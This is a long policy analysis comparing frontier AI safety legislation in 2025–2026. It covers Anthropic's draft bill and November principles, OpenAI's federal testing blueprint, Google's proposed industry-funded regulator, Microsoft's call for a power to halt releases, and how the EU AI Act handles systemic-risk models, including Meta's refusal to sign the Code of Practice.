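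Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), that risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

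The table sets the draft, as these reports and its critics describe it, beside the June framework.

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate | Evaluators who meet published standards, possibly with a licence | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who pays | Government or pooled funding suggested | The developer can pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
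| Urgent findings | No separate deadline for evaluators | Evaluator tells Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Grounds for blocking | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate report or evaluation | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | An agency or a court | A federal court |
| Weight of the evaluator's view | A finding of significant risk is enough for the agency to act | Commerce makes its own case and the court owes the evaluator no deference |
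| Later changes | Yearly review and possible agency rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

The 72-hour deadline is an improvement on the framework. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, also praised the draft's security provisions. He thought the draft handled containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July, but was otherwise much weaker.

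One complaint about Anthropic's draft was that it set no standards for evaluators, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would "inevitably compete with each other" to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The rule against fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because an evaluator paid a flat fee still wants the developer to hire it again next year. Anthropic had described the same danger in June, but its draft omitted the licensing that might have limited it.

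The power to block a model drew the angriest reaction. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Because the draft also prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, Calvin thought it would probably make such an order harder to get.

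The draft required a court's approval, which the framework had listed as an option. The draft was weaker because Commerce would have to prove more in court. Under the framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk would have been a violation in itself, and so would a failure to give the evaluator enough access. Under the draft, Commerce would have to bring its own case and show that a disaster was imminent, and the judge would decide every question afresh. A developer that had denied its evaluator access to the model might benefit, since Commerce would then have less evidence.

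Hashim also objected that the draft could not adapt. It would displace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois without letting Commerce write stronger rules, so any change would need another act of Congress. That rigidity is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own position. The company had argued since 2025 that testing methods change too fast for fixed rules, and Amodei opened his June essay by complaining about how slowly legislatures move.

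Hashim's explanation was that Anthropic was protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it. Anthropic did have grounds for concern, because the June export control directive had restricted two of its models without the kind of procedure that either the framework or the FRONTIER Act would require. That experience justifies the June framework's right to a prompt hearing and its rule that officials must treat competitors alike, but it does not explain why evaluators should need no licence.

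### The reply and the November principles

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted much of his statement with objections. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework's ideas as legislation, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

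He was less specific about blocking. The bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", he wrote, but courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power was substantial and open to abuse. He compared this standard to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and said the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. If so, officials could still have restricted Mythos as they did in June, by the method that gave Anthropic the least protection.

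Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison. He argued that workplace accidents are ordinary harms that a court can weigh against benefits, while losing control of an AI system might be permanent. He added that workplace law already lets officials obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. The June framework's temporary orders and the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would have allowed something close to this.

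Cimino also defended the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which came from California's SB 53. That law uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on, and the risk need only be foreseeable and material. Anthropic's draft instead used them to decide when the government could intervene, and required the risk to be imminent as well. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

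Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December. Meanwhile, Amodei had begun to ask for more than tests. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down in improving their models so that safety work could keep up. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of the frontier as a whole.

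The principles, quoted at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), reversed the draft on the points that had caused the most anger. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", even if the risk was not imminent, and could also block training and internal use. Amodei still wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), a federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed.

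Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they started training it and again when they started using it internally. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether safety practices worked as the company described. Anthropic had already started working with such evaluators voluntarily. Parekh compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks.

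Amodei also gave capability thresholds a larger role than before. In June, the framework had mentioned them as a possible future way to decide which developers to cover. He now proposed that an agency stop the training or release of any model that reached a certain level of ability without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Parekh explained that Amodei preferred this to a cap on the computation companies use for research because it rewards developers for making their models safer. Parekh thought the proposal would be close to a licence to train.

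Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait. Using its own model, the group predicted, with high uncertainty, that the full 60 to 90 days would add about two months to the time before AI could fully automate AI research.

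Lifland supported the testing proposals and the power to block, but doubted that any procedure could avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He still preferred having the government decide to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products. However, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" and wrote that Amodei had again asked the federal government to apply his own rules to every frontier AI company.

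## OpenAI's case for federal testing without a veto, and where Google and Microsoft stand

Eight days before Anthropic published its June 2026 framework, OpenAI released its own federal plan. Both companies wanted Congress to require outside testing of the most capable models, but Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop a release after a bad result, while OpenAI wanted to leave that decision to the developer. Three years earlier, however, OpenAI had asked for a system in which companies would need a government licence.

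### From licences to a single federal law

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. It would enforce safety standards and could revoke licences. Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, but he preferred one based on what a model could do. Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also called for a new agency and licences. Kahn (2023) noted that its proposals resembled Altman's.

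By 2025 OpenAI was asking for much less. It had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because it wanted Congress to act instead of the states. Seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as CAISI. It also asked the state to exempt smaller developers and avoid liability rules that might drive them out.

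The Code would have been a fair substitute for SB 53, because it also commits companies to a written safety framework and incident reports. A CAISI agreement covers only testing, but under OpenAI's proposal a developer that had one could have avoided California's requirements to publish a framework and report incidents. California passed SB 53 anyway, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices met both that law and the Code.

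### The Illinois liability bill

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on an Illinois bill, SB 3444, in April 2026. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the protection extended to cases where AI helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon.

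Tolomia (2026) explained in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that a developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A merely careless developer would therefore have escaped liability for a catastrophe, though negligence is normally enough for a lawsuit. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities. The bill also had no means of enforcing the safety plans it required.

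OpenAI told Wired that it supported SB 3444's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required published safety and child protection plans, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 was consistent with the liability it had accepted in its 2024 letter on SB 1047.

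OpenAI changed course in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would bring state rules closer to emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for approval. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, later called the company's blanket support an oversight.

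That explanation is hard to accept in full. The bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", and its liability protection set it apart from the laws California and New York had already passed. OpenAI's later endorsement of SB 315 is better evidence that its position had moved. SB 315, the successor to the bill Anthropic had supported, required annual outside audits. Transformer thought this was the first time OpenAI had backed such audits in a state bill. New York's legislators had removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act because the industry opposed it.

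### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes well beyond the company's 2025 request. It proposes that Congress adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, give CAISI a formal testing role, and then displace state laws on the same risks. Besides the usual risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the paper includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. OpenAI thinks this might become the most important safety issue of the coming decade and that policymakers have few ways to track it.

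The blueprint has three separate kinds of outside check.

| Check | Who does it | What it covers | When | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | CAISI | The model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk | Before public release of the most capable models | The developer publishes them and its response |
| Audit | An independent firm that the developer hires | Whether the developer follows its framework and the safety rules | Every year | Not specified |
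| Technical assessment | An organization that CAISI has certified | Self-improvement, internal use of models, security and monitoring | Periodically | CAISI receives them and advises policymakers |

Before compulsory evaluations began, Congress would make CAISI a permanent agency, fund it, and let it hire quickly at competitive salaries. CAISI would also need access to classified computers and to other agencies' weapons experts. Once it had the expertise and staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before releasing them. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release.

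The law would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not propose how long CAISI should have.

OpenAI's blueprint applies the evaluation duty to "the most capable frontier models" and the technical assessments to developers above "specified capability thresholds", but it proposes no numerical threshold and leaves policymakers to decide what those are. They would also have to decide how much a model could change before it needed another evaluation. A capability threshold is workable here because the duty begins only once the model is finished. But someone must still measure the model's capabilities first, and without a compute figure to limit which models need measuring, that would probably be the developer.

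OpenAI's proposal would give developers one commercial reason to cooperate by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline, a company could still release its model and sell it to the public, but it might lose government customers until the evaluation was complete.

OpenAI's main practical argument against a veto was that slow or repeated reviews would discourage iterative deployment, its term for releasing successive versions so that developers and users can learn from each. For example, a developer that expected a three-month review of every version would have a reason to release fewer versions with larger changes, which might make each release riskier. OpenAI also argued that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise, not a single gatekeeper, and wanted developers to remain free to share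 models with other testers before or during CAISI's review.

OpenAI argued for one federal law much as it had in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, saying that the federal government has the weapons expertise and that a single law would give companies certainty. To protect start-ups, it would limit the rules to the most severe risks and avoid burdening firms that build products on other companies' models.

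OpenAI also wrote that elected governments must determine the rules, and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. This fits poorly with leaving each release decision to the developer. If CAISI found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, the public would learn of the finding, but the company could still release the model the same day. Congress might respond with a new law months later, while the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could have acted at once.

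### Would testing without a veto work?

The most detailed criticism came two weeks later from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined what it would take to put each clause of the blueprint into practice and found that the most important duties depended on methods and institutions that did not yet exist.

There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and Khan thought even tests for cyber and weapons risks lacked common methods. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the missing measurements with frontier developers, using data they supplied. Khan warned that this could give the companies lasting influence over what counts as dangerous. She did not want to exclude them, since they employ most of the experts, but she wanted CAISI to publish its methods, have others validate them, and keep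 the final say.

Khan also objected that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all rely on the term. She pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Khan's sharpest criticism was of the deadline. She argued that CAISI would be more likely to miss deadlines when it was busy, so models would go unevaluated just when several companies were releasing them at once. A draft federal bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan thought this would cover the computing for evaluations, but that CAISI would struggle to match industry salaries and set up classified facilities. She added that publishing a warning does not prevent a release, and that suing a developer after a biological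 attack does not undo the attack.

The blueprint partly addresses the complaint about missing methods. OpenAI proposed compulsory evaluations only once CAISI was ready for them, and preemption of state laws only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". That phrase could mean either that Congress has passed the framework or that the framework is operating. If Congress kept the state laws in force until CAISI was evaluating models, it would avoid the gap Khan feared, in which state rules are gone and federal ones do not yet work. Congress could also define severe risk as the state laws define catastrophic risk.

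The lack of good measurements is also OpenAI's best argument against a veto. If nobody can reliably measure whether a model might escape human control, an official who blocked a model on that ground would be relying mostly on personal judgement, and the developer could do little to prove the official wrong. Khan herself accepted that there was real value in not having "a single government censor" between a company and a release. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because evaluators can at least watch whether a model breaks into a test system. The argument therefore supports limiting a veto to demonstrated abilities better than it supports having no veto.

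A deadline is sensible too, because without one, an understaffed agency could block a model by doing nothing. But the law doesn't have to allow automatic release when time runs out. Khan suggested a limited extension instead, which would give CAISI time to finish without letting it delay indefinitely. An extension like this is compatible with OpenAI's concern about slow reviews.

### Google's industry-funded regulator

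Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by June 2026 it was calling for national regulation of frontier models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) says the company has supported state laws requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, but does not name the laws. Google wanted the federal government to lead on national security.

Google was more critical of compute thresholds than OpenAI or Anthropic. It wrote that a count of operations alone is "both over- and under-broad in assessing risks", meaning that it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Google would still start with a threshold of 10^26 operations because other laws already use it. A standards body would then promptly replace it with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological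 or nuclear weapons. The test leaves out loss of control, which the state laws and the plans from OpenAI and Anthropic all cover. A model that was poor at both hacking and weapons science but good at evading its developer's monitoring might therefore not qualify as a frontier model.

The regulator would be a new private body, which Google calls a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Companies that had developed a frontier model would become members and fund it. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, and a federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would supervise it. Google thought this body could keep up with AI research better than a traditional agency, partly because it could pay market salaries. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast in July (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, compared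 it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers.

FINRA is a useful comparison because it can fine its members and expel them from the business. A FARO with the same powers could in effect stop a release. Google's paper says the organization would verify companies' safety practices before they launched a frontier model, but does not specify what would happen if a company failed. The American Medical Association, another of Google's examples, is less apt because doctors can choose whether to join it and state boards license them.

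At first the checks would be procedural. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an established professional audit firm would check annually whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate tests. Outside auditors might have to examine the models themselves, but only after the FARO had adopted technical standards. Meanwhile, developers would give the government early access to models that advanced the state of the art in sensitive areas.

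Google also wanted to limit what auditors saw and who read their conclusions. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, and companies could respond to findings and propose corrections before the report was finished. The final report would go confidentially to the FARO. Google wanted to protect trade secrets and was concerned that criminals might exploit published security weaknesses.

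Those are good reasons to remove sensitive details, but not to keep the whole report secret. Anthropic's framework would have the evaluator publish its disagreements with the company, and OpenAI's blueprint would have developers publish CAISI's findings, but Google's plan would require outsiders to trust a regulator that the companies fund and help run. Much would depend on how many directors were independent and how closely the federal agency supervised them, and Google left both open.

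### Microsoft's request for a power to halt releases

Microsoft has supported licensing or compulsory testing for longer than any other large company has held any one position. It made its proposal in May 2023, and its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that September that a legislative framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley was "a strong and positive step" (Smith, 2023). The framework included an independent oversight body and licences for companies developing high-risk AI, GeekWire reported.

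Microsoft, Google and xAI each made a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Microsoft also made a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, as saying that such testing helps the company stay ahead of cyberattacks and other criminal misuse.

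Events over the next two months strengthened Smith's argument for legislation. By his account, federal officials imposed the June export controls on Anthropic only after it refused to take Fable off the market, and the company then withdrew the model everywhere. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's public release and limit early access to partners they had vetted. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, noted that the two companies had faced different procedures and that the government had published no standard for either.

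Smith told Nolan that the government was right to act on an urgent risk but "only had one regulatory tool it could use". He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said it made planning impossible for businesses. His criticism also points to a weakness in OpenAI's blueprint. Leaving a veto out of the testing law would not guarantee that developers made the final decision, because officials had already restricted two companies' models without one. A law that defined the grounds for stopping a release and gave developers a right of appeal might protect them better than a law that gave CAISI no veto and left officials to improvise.

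On December 8, 2026, Microsoft asked Congress to require safety testing for the most advanced AI models. Its president, Brad Smith, said that voluntary disclosure was not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Under the proposal, the government would conduct the evaluations and could halt or delay a release it considered too dangerous, according to Faisal's *Microsoft Asks Congress to Let the Government Halt Dangerous AI Models* (2026). Smith wanted Congress to pass the law with support from both parties in the first half of 2027, without waiting for a catastrophe.

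The plan would also ban companies from developing AI built to break encryption, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. Cloud providers would have to verify the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a frontier model. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers, so it would bear some of the cost of these checks.

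Microsoft has commented on state laws such as SB 53 through BSA, a software trade group that also includes OpenAI. In January, BSA (2026) cited the California and New York laws when it urged Congress to set consistent national rules. In July, BSA asked for a single national standard, with frontier rules that "target material national security risks" and do not burden less advanced models. Microsoft's own December plan was much more specific about what those rules should let the government do.

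However, it would exempt smaller models and open-weight ones, Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*. The exemption for smaller models follows the usual aim of sparing start-ups. The one for open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. If those models become capable enough to be dangerous, a power to act before release matters most for them, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

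## Meta, Mistral and the European rules

Microsoft's plan would leave out open-weight models. The EU's AI Act excuses them from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". This matters to Meta and Mistral, which became known in AI for models that anyone could download. Both companies complained about the European rules, but when the European Commission published a code in July 2025 on how to follow them, Mistral signed it and Meta refused.

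### How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the legal test for systemic risk is whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", judged with benchmarks and other technical tools. The AI Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold must therefore show that it is an exception, while the Commission must justify designating one below it.

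A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Suppose a company decides to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company knows from its plan that it will pass the threshold and can't wait until training ends to notify the Commission.

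The developer can argue in its notification that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it poses no systemic risk. It might show that an inefficient training run produced a model no better than much smaller ones. The Act calls such cases exceptional. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

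*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives providers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

Systemic risk covers much more than the mass casualties and billion-dollar losses in the American state laws. It includes large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". CSIS points out that this includes large-scale manipulation. Testing whether a model will damage fundamental rights across a continent is much harder than testing whether it helps someone make a pathogen, which a developer can do fairly directly. Developers therefore have some reason to complain that they cannot tell what the law requires.

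The EU also has no revenue threshold for these duties, so European developers could not count on being exempt because they were small. A start-up with €20 million in sales and one model above 10^25 FLOP has the same list of duties as Google.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most European AI companies build on existing models, so they needed to know when a modification would make them responsible for the result. Under guidelines published by the European Commission (2025) in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, though Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the Commission will assess cases individually.

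Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is roughly 1.3 × 10^25. A start-up modifying the model would therefore have to use more computation than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for an entire new model before the presumption applied. Slaughter and May explain that the guidelines supply substitute figures if a company cannot find out how much computation went into the original model. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

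A European Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with all the duties of a model's original developer. Even if a company passes the one-third mark, the Commission's *General FAQ* limits its documentation duties to the modification itself.

The one-third rule spares nearly all start-ups, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is cheap and takes far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat such a modification as a significant change in systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only an indication. Because the limit is a fraction, it also allows more compute for modifications as models grow. Someone modifying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could add 3 × 10^25 without triggering the presumption, about as much as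 California's SB 1047 would have allowed a fine-tuner before treating it as a developer.

### The European campaign against rules on models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act covered only applications of AI. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, legislators decided to regulate the underlying models too (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties on model developers. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

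Their argument was strong for ordinary commercial risks. The same model can power a video game and a tool for sorting job applicants, and the company selling the recruitment tool is best placed to check it for discrimination. But that company did not train the model and may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from it. Rules on uses also do little about a criminal who downloads a model to plan a cyberattack, because the criminal can get the model without going through a regulated business. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also had a commercial interest in regulating uses, since such rules would have put most of the duties on their customers.

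The final Act regulates both uses and models, with the heaviest model duties above 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025, 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, signed a letter asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act, according to a post by Meta's Joel Kaplan that TipRanks reprinted. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral was among the European AI companies that asked for a two-year delay, and that the Commission declined.

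The campaign later won part of what it wanted. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had wanted rules on uses and not on models, but legislators did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which for now are in force while many of the rules on uses are delayed.

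### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to explain how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole code and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

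| Company | Decision | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Considered the code a workable way to meet the EU's rules |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Had not all committed themselves when Meta refused |
| Mistral | Signed | Had asked for a two-year delay |
| Aleph Alpha | Signed | Had argued in 2023 for rules on uses |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Supported the safety rules but objected to other parts, especially on copyright |
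| Meta | Refused | Cited legal uncertainty and measures beyond the Act |

The Commission promised companies that signed the code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The incentives were strong, but Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline to sign.

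Those incentives also help explain Mistral's position. It could think the law was coming too soon and still choose the simplest way to comply once the Commission had refused to delay it, so its signature is weak evidence that it had changed its mind about regulating models. OpenAI was more positive. Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Bertuzzi in 2026 that the company had "collaborated closely with the European Commission" on the Act and its codes.

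xAI's choice separates safety testing from the rest of the argument. When it signed in July 2025, the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. The safety chapter contains the code's most demanding work, including evaluations and risk assessments. A company that was otherwise hostile to the European rules was thus willing to accept their testing requirements. This fits with Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 a year earlier.

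### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on July 18, 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's AI code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his complaints that the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said that the code would slow AI development in Europe and hurt European companies, and he cited the letter from the 44 businesses as evidence that Meta was not alone.

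The second complaint has some basis. For example, the code provides for outside evaluators, with exceptions, although the Act does not require them. A company could reasonably object to promising more in a voluntary document than the law requires.

Uncertainty is a less convincing reason not to sign, because much of it comes from the Act's broad definition of systemic risk, which binds Meta whether it signs or not. A developer that doesn't sign must still evaluate its models, reduce their risks and report incidents, and it must also show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has already accepted the code as adequate, so it will probably compare Meta's methods with the code. Meta kept more freedom to design its own safety process, but it has less assurance that the Commission will accept it.

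### Open weights and Meta's change of practice

Meta's objections to SB 1047 centred on open models, which European law protects only to a limited extent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a genuinely free licence is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties. However, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A model trained with as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B would normally lose it.

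Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a broader case for openness in an essay on August 10, 2026. He warned that if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed" so that individuals would keep some power against large institutions. He also asked for lower American barriers to open models, to help them compete with Chinese ones (Reuters, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*).

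This argument is about who should control AI, and it doesn't establish whether a particular model is safe to publish. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities and then release its weights if the results are reassuring. Testing conflicts with openness only when the results are bad, which is also when testing before release matters most, because the developer cannot take back published weights.

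Meta has become more selective about what it publishes. It released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. On the day of Zuckerberg's essay, it published Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. In September it still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released its more capable Muse Wonder in October, it again did not say whether the weights would follow, and that Zuckerberg had signalled caution.

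Publishing Muse Wonder's weights would probably not free Meta from the AI Act's heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk. Meta says the model matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, so its training probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Constantin thought the decision on the weights would determine Meta's duties under the Act, but that would be true only if the model did not pose systemic risk.

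Muse Glimmer is more likely to qualify for the exemption. It has 30 billion parameters, so by the standard formula Meta would have needed about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many as it used for Llama 3.1 405B. But Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it on the outputs of a stronger model. Its compute figure leaves out the compute used to train that teacher model, just as DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 left out the cost of its teacher. In his essay, Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". As developers rely more on distillation, a small model's compute figure becomes a less reliable guide to its abilities.

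### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on the most advanced models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to developers with turnover below €500 million. A company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €3 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

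The European Commission has started gently. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice" of the AI Office, which enforces these rules and intends to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. The Commission has little choice but to be selective, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It plans to draw on its scientific panel and specialist safety firms, but it competes with the companies it regulates for the same experts.

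Industry groups say that the Act makes companies hire lawyers instead of engineers. Bertuzzi thought that Europeans might get some advanced models a few weeks late while developers finish their compliance work, and that safer models might be worth the delay. Campaigners worry more about weak enforcement. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights.

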